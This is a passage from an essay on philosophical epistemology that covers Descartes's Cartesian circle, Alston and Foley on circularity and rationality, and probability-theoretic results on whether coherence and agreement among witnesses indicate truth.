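Descartes also had an explanation of why people disagree about first principles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes' Epistemology*, he thought that every mind contains the same basic notions, but that many people can't see them because of opinions they picked up from their senses in childhood. In his view, the axioms of geometry agree with the senses, so everyone accepts them and goes wrong only in working out what follows. But in metaphysics the first principles conflict with old habits of thought, so a reader has to work hard to see them.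 Descartes could therefore agree with Chappell that reasoning leads to the truth only from the right starting points, while holding that everybody already has them.

### From doubt to God

To get rid of his childhood opinions, Descartes resolved to set aside anything he could find the slightest reason to doubt. He compared himself to an architect who digs out the sand before laying foundations on rock. He wanted to find out which beliefs would survive the strongest doubts he could raise. He didn't claim that all his opinions were false, and he remarked that no sane person seriously doubts that there is a world or that people have bodies. But Pierre Gassendi, one of his first critics, thought that treating everything as false looked more like adopting a new prejudice than giving up an old one.

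Descartes noted that the senses sometimes mislead us about distant things. It seemed absurd to doubt that he was sitting by the fire in a dressing gown, holding a piece of paper, but he might be dreaming. Two and three make five even in a dream, so he needed a stronger doubt for arithmetic. Perhaps an all-powerful God, or an evil demon, had given him a mind that went wrong about the things that seemed most obvious.

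Descartes finds one belief that survives this doubt, his belief that he exists. If he tries to doubt it, he is thinking, and he must exist to think, so no deceiver can make him wrong about it. Philosophers call this argument the cogito, from the Latin "cogito, ergo sum" ("I think, therefore I am").

Descartes then asked what made him so sure of it, and found only that he perceived it clearly and distinctly. A perception is clear if it is present to an attentive mind, and distinct if the mind separates it sharply from everything else. This suggested a general rule, that whatever he perceived clearly and distinctly was true. But the demon might have made him go wrong even there, so he tried to prove that his creator was no deceiver. In outline, the proof runs:

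1. I have the idea of an infinite and perfect being.
2. A cause must contain at least as much reality as its effect.
3. I am finite and imperfect, so I can't have produced this idea myself.
4. So a perfect being, God, exists and gave me the idea.
5. A perfect being would not deceive me, since deception is a defect.
6. So God did not give me a mind that goes wrong even when I use it properly, and what I perceive clearly and distinctly is true.

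People make mistakes, and a perfect creator might seem responsible for them. Descartes replied that our will reaches further than our understanding, so we often assent to things we don't clearly perceive. On this account, anyone who errs has misused their mind and could have avoided the error by withholding judgment. It follows that nobody could be both careful and badly wrong, as Caligula and the counter-inductivist are supposed to be.

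His treatment of atheists shows how far he took this. Fordham University's *The Cartesian Circle*, a selection from the *Meditations* and from Descartes's exchanges with his critics, includes his answer about an atheist geometer who can see very clearly that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles. Descartes denied that this man *knows* it in the strict sense, because he can't rule out that something is deceiving him. The critics had added that the atheist might have arguments of his own that there is no God. Descartes replied that such arguments are unsound, so someone can always point out their flaws, and the atheist will then have to abandon his view.

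Chappell would ask what happens if the atheist reasons without error but rejects one of Descartes's premises. The second is an obvious candidate. Many modern readers don't find it evident that reality comes in degrees, or that a finite mind couldn't form the idea of an infinite being by imagining itself without limits. If they are wrong, it is hard to see what contradiction would show it. So whether or not the proof is circular, it seems to need a starting point that some careful people lack.

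### Arnauld's objection

The theologian Antoine Arnauld read the *Meditations* before publication and asked how Descartes avoided reasoning in a circle. Descartes trusts his clear and distinct perceptions because a truthful God made him. But his proof that such a God exists rests on premises he accepts because he perceives them clearly and distinctly. Arnauld concluded that we would have to trust clear and distinct perception before we could prove that it deserves trust. The proof therefore gives someone who doubts such perception little reason to trust it.

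Descartes answered that he needed God's guarantee only for things he remembered having proved. While he follows the proof about the angles of a triangle, he can't help believing its conclusion. Later, when he only remembers having proved it, he can wonder whether his mind is prone to go wrong even about what seems most evident. Knowing that God is no deceiver removes this doubt. He doesn't need the guarantee to prove God's existence, because he can't doubt that proof while attending to it.

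Descartes can't keep his attention on the proof of God forever. As soon as he thinks about something else, he can wonder whether a defective mind produced it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares him to Sisyphus, whose boulder rolled back down the hill each time he had nearly got it to the top.

Some interpreters avoid this problem by holding that a few truths, including the cogito and the premises about God, were never open to doubt, so Descartes could rely on them before he had established his rule. But he says a deceiver might mislead him about the sum of two and three, and it is hard to see why simple addition should be less secure than a principle about how much reality a cause contains.

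Lex Newman and Alan Nelson take Descartes's doubt to apply to everything and look for a way to end it. On their reading, someone who meditates on God often enough no longer needs the proof, because God's existence becomes as evident to them as the fact that two is even. The thought of a deceiving creator is then immediately self-defeating, like the thought that one doesn't exist. Doubts about memory no longer matter either, because the meditator doesn't have to remember the proof.

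According to the encyclopedia, specialists generally agree that Descartes did not commit the crude fallacy that students learn to find in his work. *Circling Descartes* partly dissents, arguing that a damaging circle remains despite all his replies.

Richard Foley's objection doesn't depend on settling this. Suppose, he writes in *Intellectual Trust in Oneself and Others* (2001), that nobody can doubt that God exists or that such a God would not let us find falsehoods indubitable. It still doesn't follow that these things are true, since our minds might be made so that we can't doubt certain falsehoods. Anyone who appeals to God's goodness to rule this out has assumed the point in dispute. Newman and Nelson's meditator, for whom the demon has become unthinkable, is in the same position, because he can no longer state the worry but hasn't shown it to be groundless.

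Descartes may have seen this. In one reply he imagines someone objecting that what we are firmly convinced of might appear false to God or an angel, and so be false "absolutely speaking". He asks why that should bother us, if our conviction is so firm that we can never have reason to doubt it. The philosopher Thomas Lennon objected that if Descartes wanted only firm conviction, he could have got it from a pill. Descartes wanted people to be certain through understanding, so a pill that merely made them unable to think of objections would not be enough. But a demon could presumably make a pill that also gave them the experience of understanding.

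### Frankfurt and the self-support of reason

In *Demons, Dreamers, and Madmen* (1970), Harry Frankfurt argued that Descartes was trying to prove something more modest than his critics supposed. On Frankfurt's reading, Descartes is answering a sceptic who says that reason undermines itself. The sceptic doesn't have to trust reason herself. As Foley explains, she can assume for the sake of argument that our faculties are reliable, use them as rigorously as possible, and try to show that they produce evidence of their own unreliability.

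If that is the charge, Descartes can use reason to answer it. He shows that someone who reasons carefully arrives at a God who guarantees reason, not at a demon who corrupts it. For this purpose, whether God exists matters less than whether reason leads to the conclusion that he does. Similarly, an accountant can use a firm's books to check whether they are consistent without arguing in a circle. Her argument would be circular only if she took their consistency as proof that the money was in the bank.

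Descartes's result is therefore about coherence. It isn't trivial, because some outlooks would fail the test. If a woman believes whatever her grandfather told her, and he told her never to believe him, her outlook undermines itself. But many outlooks would pass, including that of a demon's victim whose reasoning led him to believe in a truthful God.

Frankfurt at first closed the gap between coherence and truth by suggesting that Descartes understood truth as coherence. He withdrew this in 1978 because he could find no textual evidence for it, and because whenever Descartes explains what truth is, he describes it as a thought's agreement with its object. The retraction leaves Descartes's argument in a worse position, because if truth is agreement with reality, a proof that reason supports itself doesn't establish that reason is right. Ernest Sosa and Michael Della Rocca have since revived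 interest in coherence readings, according to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry.

### Regress, circle and assumption

Descartes's difficulty is an instance of a much older one, raised by the ancient sceptics, whose arguments survive mainly in the works of Sextus Empiricus. Suppose I say that a bridge is safe, and you ask how I know. I say that an engineer inspected it, and you ask how I know that. If you keep asking, I can keep giving new reasons for ever, return to something I have already said, or stop at a claim for which I give no reason. None of these would satisfy someone who had doubts at the start. Descartes hoped to stop at claims that nobody could doubt while attending to them. Arnauld accused him of returning to something he had already said.

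The sceptics also raised the problem of the criterion. To sort true beliefs from false ones, we seem to need a good method. But to tell whether a method is good, we need to check whether it delivers true beliefs, so we must already have sorted some of them. People who start from a method are called methodists, and people who start from particular judgments are called particularists. A particularist might begin with the fact that he is sitting by the fire, and reject any theory of knowledge that implies he doesn't know it. Descartes was a methodist, and thought it better not to look for the truth at all than to look for it without a method. He had some reason to distrust particular judgments, since nearly everyone before the new science of his century had found it obvious that the earth stood still.

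Neither approach gives us a neutral standard. The woman who thinks the world began five minutes ago could be a particularist who puts that belief high on her list of things she knows. She could also be a methodist who starts from the rule that apparent traces of a distant past are never evidence of one. We would choose other judgments and another rule, but she could ask us to defend our choice.

People who agree on every premise may still not reach the same conclusion. In *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), Lewis Carroll imagined a tortoise who grants that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. Achilles expects him to conclude that the two sides are equal to each other, but the tortoise doesn't yet accept that if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. Achilles asks him to accept this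 as well, and writes it down as a third premise. The tortoise accepts it, but then asks why he has to accept the conclusion if all three premises are true. That calls for a fourth premise, which raises the same question again, and Achilles is still adding premises months later.

The usual lesson is that a rule of inference can't function as just another premise. At some point a person has to move from premises to conclusion, and if he isn't disposed to do so, no further premise will make him. But the tortoise accepts that the conclusion follows from things he believes and still doesn't believe it. Most philosophers would count that as incoherent, so he isn't a good example of someone who is coherent and wrong. Inferences from experience offer better examples of careful people who don't take the step that we take, such as the counter-inductivist.

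### Alston on epistemic circularity

The sceptics' options look equally hopeless only if circular arguments are never useful. In *Epistemic Circularity*, Alston (1986) argued that some are. His example tries to show that sense perception is reliable by checking its record. Someone believes she sees a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. I look, and there is one. After many such checks, I find that 97 per cent of the perceptual beliefs in my sample were true, and I conclude that perception is reliable.

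The argument is circular because I used my eyes to establish its premises, even though the conclusion isn't one of them. A camera wouldn't help, because somebody would have to look at the photographs. Nor would pointing out that people who trust their senses make successful predictions, since we find out whether a prediction succeeded by looking. Alston calls it epistemic circularity when we rely on a source of belief to show that the same source is reliable. He thinks we probably can't avoid it for perception, memory, introspection or reasoning. He leaves open that an argument like Descartes's, which doesn't start from sense experience, might show without circularity that the senses are reliable, though such an argument would still rely on reasoning.

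Alston's defence of the circular argument depends on what it takes to be justified in believing that there is a goldfinch. Suppose I am justified if it looks to me as though there is one and I have no strong reason to think otherwise. Then I can be justified in believing each of my premises without first having a justified belief that my senses are reliable. If the premises are justified and support the conclusion, I can become justified in believing it by inferring it from them.

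A critic may say that the bird's looking a certain way isn't enough to justify my belief, and that I must also be justified in believing that such looks are a good guide. Alston replies that the critic could then make the same complaint about the combination of the look and the extra belief, and so on without end. At some point, a condition has to justify a belief without anyone first showing that it does. Alston asks why we shouldn't allow this at the start if we have to allow it eventually.

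The argument can't convince someone who truly distrusts the senses, because that person won't accept its premises. But it can help someone who relies on her senses all day and has begun to wonder, as Descartes did, whether she has any good reason to. Alston says that we can support any belief as firmly as we like, but we can't also show that each premise we used is justified, and each premise behind those, until no question is left. We have only a few sources of belief, so we would soon be relying on the claim we were trying to establish.

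He compares this failure with the much smaller achievement of being justified. A child who sees the goldfinch can be justified in believing it is there even if she has never defended a belief. If justification required having already given a defence, almost nobody would be justified in believing anything.

Even so, bad sources can support themselves in the same way. Someone who trusts his dreams more than his eyes might check whether last night's dream was accurate by going back to sleep and dreaming that it was. He keeps a record and finds that 97 per cent of his dreams came true. His argument has the same form as Alston's. We think it fails because dreaming that something is so doesn't justify believing it, so his premises are unjustified. But he disagrees about what justifies a belief. Alston claimed only that circularity doesn't prevent the argument about perception from succeeding *if*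 perceptual experience justifies beliefs in the way he supposed, and the dreamer can make the same conditional claim about dreams.

An epistemically circular argument may give its user a justified belief, but it can't serve as a neutral standard, because the dreamer's success feels just like ours from the inside.

### Is Chappell's last step true by definition?

*Philosophical Pluralism and Modest Dogmatism* ends its argument with the claim that no neutral standard could reveal an irreparable error. That claim is nearly true by definition.

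Suppose Caligula finds a sealed book about which he has no opinion. He could decide to believe whatever it says about ethics without contradicting any of his beliefs. If the book condemns torture and he sticks to his decision, he will correct his mistake, so in one sense he could accept a test that reveals it. But nothing in his outlook gives him a reason to trust this book over one that praises torture, so reasoning wouldn't have led him to it. The step holds only if a neutral standard is one that each person's starting points give them a reason to accept.

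A test might also reveal an error without showing where it is. Suppose a woman learns, from a test she has good reason to trust, that one of her hundred firmest moral convictions is false. She can't replace it with a true one because she doesn't know which it is, but she can make a modest repair by holding all of them a little less firmly. For the step to be strictly true, we have to call an error irreparable only if reasoning can't lead the person to even this modest repair.

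Once we understand the terms in these ways, nobody can reasonably reject the step. It describes what an irreparable error would be like but leaves open whether there could be one. Descartes could accept it, but he would say that people who assent only to what they clearly and distinctly perceive can't go wrong, so careful thinking is itself the neutral standard and every error is reparable. The disagreement is about whether a person can be coherent and still mistaken. If that is impossible, coherence is a sufficient test, but if it is possible, we can't devise a test that is certain to reach such a person.

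The standard is also one that *every* coherent person has reason to accept, but people in an actual dispute can often manage with much less. Two historians who disagree about the date of a charter may both trust chemists' analysis of the ink. The woman who believes the world is five minutes old would reject that evidence, but she isn't part of their dispute. Such shared tests are harder to find in philosophy, especially when the disagreement is about what counts as evidence.

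Alston's account also helps explain how people can know things they can't prove to every doubter. Someone who sees a goldfinch may know it is there even though she couldn't prove it to one of the dreamers. If knowledge requires a reliable source, she has one, and if it requires justification, on Alston's view she could have that without first defending her eyesight to everyone who doubts it.

In reply to the reader who thought his argument led to scepticism, Chappell admits that anyone who reaches the truth in philosophy has been lucky in their starting points, but says that such luck is compatible with being reliable. A woman who was lucky to be born with good eyes doesn't see by luck each time she looks. He adds that the sceptic would need a reason for doubt, and that any reason she offered would be one more disputed philosophical thesis. Philosophers may still find it hard to tell whether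 they have been lucky in their starting points or only think so, and Chappell responds to this difficulty with a policy of default trust.

### Foley's rationality without guarantees

Foley responds to the failure of Descartes's project by giving up the search for guarantees. For the first half of the twentieth century, he says, many leading philosophers still hoped for something close to them. They thought that certain basic beliefs were immune to error, that other beliefs were justified if the basic ones supported them, and that people who regulated their opinions in this way could be sure they were not deeply mistaken. Foley thinks this programme failed, and that newer ones fail for the same reason. One example is Davidson's argument that most beliefs must be true. The argument is long and intricate, and a sceptic can doubt whether we are any good at judging such arguments. All inquiry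 therefore needs what Foley calls an "intellectual leap of faith".

He then asks what a person can still demand of herself. In a passage quoted in First Things' *Irrationality and Intellectual Flaws*, he answers that she should live up to her "own deepest intellectual convictions and standards". Her opinions are rational if they could survive the most severe criticism she could direct at them. Foley accepts that someone could pass this test and be wrong about nearly everything, for example if she were a brain in a vat whose experiences came from a computer. He allows that the people who trust their dreams, another of his examples, might conceivably pass too.

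A review of Foley's book in *Logical Analysis and History of Philosophy* (2005) points out that the test concerns what would happen *if* a person examined her opinions properly, so she can't become rational by declining to think. She may fail the test because she isn't confident enough of an opinion for it to withstand scrutiny, or because the opinion conflicts with her other beliefs. Foley (2009) also says in *Intellectual Self-Trust, Rational Belief, and Invulnerability to Self-Criticism* that we should not trust ourselves without restriction.

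Foley's account keeps much of Descartes. His thinker examines her opinions from her own point of view, with truth as her aim, and may reject what everyone around her believes if it doesn't stand up. But Foley drops the assurance that she will be right at the end, and with it the expectation that other careful people will agree with her. In Chappell's terms, she has something close to procedural rationality. Chappell would call the dreamers substantively irrational and Foley would not call them irrational at all, but the two could agree on everything else about them.

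Alston (1989), in *Foley's Theory of Epistemic Rationality*, thought the loss was too great. He was discussing an earlier version of the theory, on which a belief is rational if the believer would find a convincing argument for it on careful reflection. He noted that all of a person's beliefs could be rational in this sense even if all or most of them were false. If the aim is to believe truths, he asked, why should we care whether someone meets this standard? Suppose a friend tells you that the rational thing for Smith to believe is that a certain investment is sound. You would feel misled if you learned that your friend meant only that Smith, with his weird standards, would approve of the belief on reflection.

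Alston also objected that the theory ignores how a belief was formed. In an example he takes from Roderick Firth, Holmes and Watson have the same evidence that the coachman is guilty. Holmes infers the coachman's guilt from the evidence, while Watson ignores the evidence and believes the coachman is guilty because he thinks coachmen tend to be criminals. Under the theory, Watson's belief is still rational if he would see on reflection that the evidence makes a good case for it. Foley replied that the fault lies in Watson's character or his way of forming beliefs, not in the belief. He also proposed a stricter kind of rationality, which requires Watson to believe that he has a good argument. Alston answered that Watson could hold this further belief and still think the coachman guilty only because of his prejudice.

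This second objection seems right, but a follower of Foley could meet it by requiring people to hold their beliefs because of the reasons that would survive their scrutiny. The first objection can't be met this way, because Foley set out to allow for rational people with mostly false beliefs. According to the review, he answers that philosophers have confused two questions. One is whether a belief qualifies as knowledge, which may require a reliable source. The other is whether a person can defend her beliefs from her own point of view. Foley thinks both questions are legitimate, and that a theory of rational belief shouldn't also have to serve as part of a theory of knowledge.

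Whether it matters more that grounds indicate the truth or that they look good on reflection depends on who is asking. In Alston's example, someone choosing a senior executive wants to know whether the candidates form their beliefs on grounds that indicate the truth. A candidate making up her own mind wants such grounds too, but she can identify them only by thinking as hard as she can and judging which ones look good to her. One of Foley's dreamers would do the same and decide to rely on her dreams.

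## What probability theory proves about coherence and truth

Foley's dreamer may be wrong about nearly everything, but if her beliefs are coherent, she has what Chappell calls "a chance at being right". How much this should reassure her depends on what "a chance" means.

### Two senses of "a chance"

A person whose beliefs contradict each other must be wrong about something. Removing the contradiction gives him a chance of being right, in the sense that the contradiction no longer rules it out, but he may also give up a true belief. Suppose the promise-keeper is wrong that nobody may ever break a promise and right that he ought to take the injured child to hospital. If he gives up the rule, his remaining belief is true. If he keeps the rule and concludes that he should walk past the child, he is wrong about both, whereas before he was wrong only about the rule.

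In philosophy, even this modest chance is doubtful. *BonJourian Coherentism*, a critical chapter on the philosopher Laurence BonJour, points out that philosophical disputes are typically about claims that are necessarily true or necessarily false. If pain on Tuesdays matters, it presumably matters in every possible world. If so, the Tuesday man's view could not have been true, even though nobody can derive a contradiction from it. If consistency means that all of one's beliefs are true together in some possible world, it is exactly as hard to reach as truth on such questions. Careful reasoners can try to remove every contradiction they can find, but their views may still be impossible.

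In the other sense, a chance is a number. Suppose there are exactly ten coherent moral outlooks, one of them true, and faultless reasoning leads each person from their starting points to one of the ten. If all we know about a stranger is that she has reasoned faultlessly, we might say that she has one chance in ten of being right. This number measures our ignorance of where she started. If we learned that she started where Caligula did, we could predict that she would reach his outlook, however often she repeated the reasoning.

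A thermometer would give a different reading if the room were warmer, but her reasoning would end at the same outlook whichever of the ten were true. To argue that her reasoning responds to the truth in a similar way, a defender of coherence has to suppose that people's starting beliefs depend in some way on the truth. Probability theory can't establish that they do, but we can use it to work out what would follow if they did.

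### Lewis's witnesses

The philosopher C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that agreement can turn weak evidence into strong evidence, as when unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story. In *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement*, Roche gives the example of a crime with ten equally likely suspects, one of whom is Smith. Suppose, for illustration, that each witness names the culprit half the time and otherwise picks one of the nine innocent suspects at random.

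Out of 360 such crimes, Smith commits 36. The first witness names him in 18 of those and, by mistake, in 18 of the other 324. So if one witness names Smith, the probability that he did it rises from 10 to 50 per cent. The second witness names Smith in 9 of the 18 cases where the first was right. In the 18 cases where she was wrong, he makes the same mistake in only 1, because he accuses an innocent person only half the time and has nine to choose from. So when both name Smith, they are right in 9 cases out of 10.

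If the second witness copies the first, the probability stays at 50 per cent. If both witnesses guess, each names Smith a tenth of the time whether or not he did it, so the probability stays at 10 per cent.

We can get the same results by multiplying odds. A witness who is right half the time is nine times as likely to name Smith if he is guilty as if he is innocent, so each independent report naming him multiplies the odds of his guilt by nine. The odds start at 1 to 9 and become even after one report, 9 to 1 after two, and 81 to 1 after three. The table gives the probability of Smith's guilt for witnesses of different quality.

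| How often each witness names the culprit | After one witness names Smith | After two independent witnesses name him |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 20% | 20% | 36% |
| 10% (guessing) | 10% | 10% |
| 5% | 5% | 2% |

Agreement helps, then, only if the sources are independent and already somewhat reliable. In *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, Olsson (2002) explains that reports are independent in the relevant sense if, once we know who committed the crime, hearing one report doesn't help us predict another. Reports can meet this condition even though, before we know who did it, hearing a somewhat reliable witness name Smith makes us expect the next one to name him too. Olsson adds that witnesses who are never wrong don't need to agree, because one is enough.

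Lewis thought it absurd that unreliable witnesses could serve the truth if they "fudged their stories into agreement". Philosophers deliberately adjust their beliefs until they fit together. The fit they produce this way is no new evidence for those beliefs, just as a detective who asked witnesses to alter their statements until they matched would get a coherent story but no new evidence for it. Any fit a philosopher found before adjusting her beliefs could be evidence if they came from separate and fairly reliable sources, but many of a person's moral beliefs come from the same few parents, teachers and books. Huemer (2006), in his review of Olsson's *Against Coherence*, notes a similar problem with memory. Someone who seems to remember one event is more likely to seem to remember others that fit it.

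### Can agreement create credibility from nothing?

Lewis held that each report must have some credibility of its own. BonJour denied this in 1985, arguing that enough agreement among independent witnesses will leave truth-telling as the only available explanation, even if the witnesses are known to be habitual liars.

BonJour is right about some liars, because a source can be wrong more often than right and still have the credibility that Lewis required. If there are ten suspects, a witness who names the culprit 20 per cent of the time is usually wrong, but she is right twice as often as someone who guesses. If five such witnesses independently name Smith, the probability that he did it is about 86 per cent. A witness who names the culprit only 5 per cent of the time does worse than a guesser, and the more such witnesses accuse Smith, the less likely he is to be guilty.

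BonJour's claim is also tempting for a reason that Roche takes from Olsson and Tomoji Shogenji. We can assume that witnesses are somewhat reliable without noticing it, by saying that each is as likely to be a truth-teller as a liar. With ten suspects there are nine ways to lie, so a witness whose testimony is no better than a guess is nine times as likely to be a liar as a truth-teller. A witness with even odds of honesty is right half the time, rather than one time in ten.

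Roche thinks coherentists can accept this arithmetic. Coherentism about justification is the view that beliefs are justified by belonging to a coherent system rather than by resting on foundations. Roche suggests that it is fair to test this view by asking whether coherence helps when we don't know if a person's ways of forming beliefs are reliable. He treats not knowing as even odds that they are, and on that assumption coherence does help. But even odds are generous when there are many ways to be wrong, as there are in philosophy, and someone who doubts a whole class of beliefs need not grant them.

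#### BonJour's argument about beliefs

Besides witnesses, BonJour's case for coherentism relied on beliefs that arise spontaneously, as when we look up and find ourselves believing that it is raining. He required a justified system to include the belief that a good variety of these spontaneous beliefs are reliable, so that new ones keep arriving and could upset it. If such a system stays coherent and stable for a long time, BonJour argued, the best explanation is that the spontaneous beliefs are regularly caused by what they are about, and that the system as a whole roughly matches reality. Otherwise, new observations would probably have disrupted it.

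A demon or a mad scientist could also keep feeding a person beliefs that fit together. According to *BonJourian Coherentism*, BonJour replied that such hypotheses are extremely improbable before we look at any evidence. He conceded that the hypothesis that our beliefs match reality is also highly unlikely in advance, but thought it less unlikely than its rivals. His argument therefore depends on how probable we judge these hypotheses to be in advance, and a sceptic may judge them differently.

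Even if the argument works, it helps little with philosophical error. The woman who thinks the world is five minutes old gets the same spontaneous beliefs from her eyes and ears as everyone else, and nothing she sees will ever contradict her system. Caligula may spontaneously approve of a scream, but it is hard to see how a fact about what is good could have caused his approval. BonJour offered his coherentism as a theory of empirical knowledge and was a foundationalist about what we can know without experience. He later distanced himself from his original position, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*.

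#### Huemer's reply

Michael Huemer proved in 1997 that if the testimony of two witnesses is individually worthless as evidence and independent in Olsson's sense, it is also worthless when combined. He later decided that this didn't refute coherentism, and *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* summarizes his reasons. A coherentist has to exclude witnesses who copy each other, but doesn't have to accept Olsson's whole definition of independence. The coherentist only needs to require that, once the first witness has named Smith as the culprit, the second is more likely to name Smith if he is guilty than if he is innocent.

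An example with two sisters shows how this could happen. There is one chance in ten that both always tell the truth, and nine in ten that both always lie, each independently accusing a random innocent suspect. Of 900 crimes with ten suspects, Smith committed 90. In 9 of those the sisters are honest and both name him, and in the other 81 they lie and accuse someone else. Of the 810 crimes he didn't commit, the sisters are honest in 81 and never name him. In the remaining 729 they lie, and the first sister names him in 81, while both name him in 9. One sister's accusation is therefore right in 9 cases out of 90, which is no better than guessing. When both accuse him, they are right in 9 cases out of 18, so two reports that are each uninformative on their own together raise the probability of his guilt from 10 to 50 per cent.

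Huemer noticed that in any case like this, the witnesses' agreement in *not* naming Smith must also raise the probability that he is guilty. If neither sister names him, it rises slightly, to 11 per cent, because liars avoid naming the culprit. Coherentists presumably don't want to say that witnesses support a claim when neither of them makes it. To avoid this, Huemer proposed instead that a single report is worthless if the probability of Smith's guilt stays the same when one witness names him *and the other doesn't*.

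This removes the awkward consequence but seems to give Lewis most of what he wanted. Suppose we have heard one witness accuse Smith and are waiting for the other. If the second agrees, the probability that he is guilty will be higher than it was at the start, and if she doesn't, it will be the same. On average it will be higher, so the first report has already raised it a little. A coherentist could answer that the report has this credibility because the second witness might agree. But we would still need to know something about how the witnesses are connected to each other and to the facts. Huemer admits in his review that it is no clearer how a coherentist could justify assuming this than how one could justify assuming independence and some initial credibility. He doesn't find coherentism plausible, and defends it only against the charge that probability theory refutes it.

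### Are more coherent stories more likely to be true?

Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994 that beliefs that fit together better are often no more likely to be true, even if they are independent and somewhat reliable. In a story of theirs that Olsson retells, a detective has good evidence that Mr Dunnit committed a murder, but a credible witness claims to have seen Dunnit two hundred miles away at the time. The detective then finds good evidence that Dunnit has an identical twin, whom the witness mistook for him. The detective's beliefs fit together much better once he adds the twin. But he has only added a belief to the ones he already held, and a longer list of claims is never more likely to be wholly true than a shorter list it contains.

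Luc Bovens and Olsson replied in 2002 that this ignores where the claims come from. The detective has evidence for the twin, and we have to count it. Suppose one of our original witnesses names Smith, and another person says that Smith's car was at the scene. The car would be there nine times in ten if Smith were guilty and one time in ten if he were innocent. The second person reports a car 80 per cent of the time when it is there and 10 per cent of the time when it isn't. Before either report, the claim that Smith did it has a probability of 10 per cent, and the claim that he did it *and* his car was there has a probability of 9 per cent. The first report alone raises the shorter claim to 50 per cent, and the two reports together raise the longer one to 80 per cent. The longer claim is now more probable than the shorter one was after one report, because more evidence supports it.

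#### Two impossibility results

Klein and Warfield's objection fails, but two later results are harder to rebut. In *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings* (2006), Bovens and Stephan Hartmann prove that greater coherence doesn't always make a set of reports more credible, even when other things are equal. Their proof assumes that coherence belongs to whole sets of claims, that it depends only on the probabilities of those claims and their combinations, and that for any two sets, one is at least as coherent as the other.

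Their proof compares two stories, each made of three claims from independent and equally reliable sources. The first four columns describe the claims before any source reports them. In the fifth column, a source is ten times as likely to report a claim if the claim is true as if it is false, and in the last column, only twice as likely.

| | All true | One false | Two false | All false | Wholly true, given good sources | Wholly true, given poor sources |
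|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story A | 5% | 30% | 10% | 55% | 61% | 17% |
| Story B | 5% | 20% | 70% | 5% | 65% | 15% |

With good sources, two false reports at once are very unlikely, so the main danger is that exactly one claim is false, and story B is safer against that. With poor sources, two false reports are a serious possibility, and story B is much more exposed to it. If story A is more coherent, the case with good sources is a counterexample to the idea that more coherent stories are more credible, and if story B is more coherent, the case with poor sources is. This holds for any measure of coherence, because the proof doesn't depend on a particular one. Bovens and Hartmann think the weakest assumption is that we can always rank two sets by coherence. Perhaps neither of these stories is more coherent than the other.

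In *The Impossibility of Coherence*, Olsson (2005) reaches a similar conclusion from only two witnesses who say the same thing. In his model, each witness either knows the answer or picks one at random, and we don't know which. Suppose both witnesses name Smith. If half of all witnesses know the answer, the probability that Smith is guilty is 93 per cent when there are ten suspects and 90 per cent when there are two. If only one witness in ten knows, the figures are 33 and 60 per cent. Any measure that counts the agreement as more coherent in one of the two cases than in the other will therefore sometimes give the higher score to the less probable claim. Olsson proves the general result for every measure that doesn't give all such agreements the same score. He holds the witnesses' reliability fixed but lets the initial probability of the claim vary.

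Huemer rejects some of these conditions. He argues that coherence can't depend only on the content of the reports, because two people telling the same story seems to be an example of coherence, while one person telling it twice does not. He also thinks that "other things being equal" should mean that each claim in one set starts out as probable as its counterpart in the other. Under that condition, sets that are more coherent on Shogenji's measure are more likely to be true. The measure divides the probability that all the claims are true by the product of their separate probabilities. Olsson had objected that the separate probabilities help determine coherence on this measure, so we can't hold them fixed and vary the coherence freely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that holding enough things fixed makes coherence a sign of truth by definition.

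The impossibility results concern what is true in every case. In computer simulations that the encyclopedia cites, Staffan Angere found that, for almost all the well-known measures of coherence, greater coherence usually came with greater probability. That is encouraging for detectives, whose witnesses are often independent and more reliable than guessers. It doesn't help someone who is unsure whether her starting points have either quality.

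### Learning from evidence

People also gather new evidence, which might correct a bad start. Probability theorists have proved theorems about this for Bayesians, people whose degrees of confidence obey the laws of probability and who revise them by the rule we applied earlier to multiply odds. To adapt an example of Worsnip's, someone who is 70 per cent confident that it will rain and 40 per cent confident that it won't breaks those laws and is therefore incoherent. A prior is the probability a person gives a hypothesis before taking in the evidence at issue.

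Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that a Bayesian will almost certainly reach the truth if she sees enough data. Suppose she wants to know how often a coin lands heads. If one of her hypotheses is true and each predicts a different long-run pattern of tosses, then with probability 1 her confidence will concentrate increasingly on the true hypothesis as the tosses continue.

However, this probability is her own. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (2018) explains that the theorem guarantees success only on a set of hypotheses to which her prior gives probability 1, so it is of little use if she has chosen her prior badly. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) illustrates this with someone who is certain from the start that an unknown quantity is zero. The theorem applies to him too, but it guarantees that he will learn the right value only if that value is zero, because he gives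 every other value no probability.

With a simple coin, a person can avoid missing the truth by spreading her prior over every possible bias. David Freedman showed in 1963 that with more complicated subjects, the set of truths she would miss can be very large even if her prior looks sensible. In 1965, Lorraine Schwartz found a stronger condition, which *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016) discusses. Roughly, it requires the prior to give some probability to hypotheses whose predictions are as close as we like to the true ones. A person can check whether her prior meets this condition only if she already knows where the truth might be.

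David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a companion result about agreement in 1962. If two Bayesians see the same evidence, and neither gives zero probability to anything the other thinks might happen, each can be certain that their predictions about all future observations will converge.

Suppose one woman begins as if she had already seen a coin land heads once and tails once, and another as if she had seen twenty heads and two tails. The first gives the next toss a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, and the second gives it 91 per cent. After 100 tosses with 70 heads, their estimates are 70 and 74 per cent, and after 1,000 tosses with 700 heads, they differ by only half a percentage point. This is the best case for thinking that starting points don't matter much.

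*Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that the condition about what is possible is essentially necessary for this kind of agreement. Like Doob's theorem, the result about agreement describes what a Bayesian expects. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) notes that, on its Bayesian reading, the result concerns only a Bayesian's beliefs. Two people who both exclude the truth can come to agree on something false.

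### Careful learners who never find the truth

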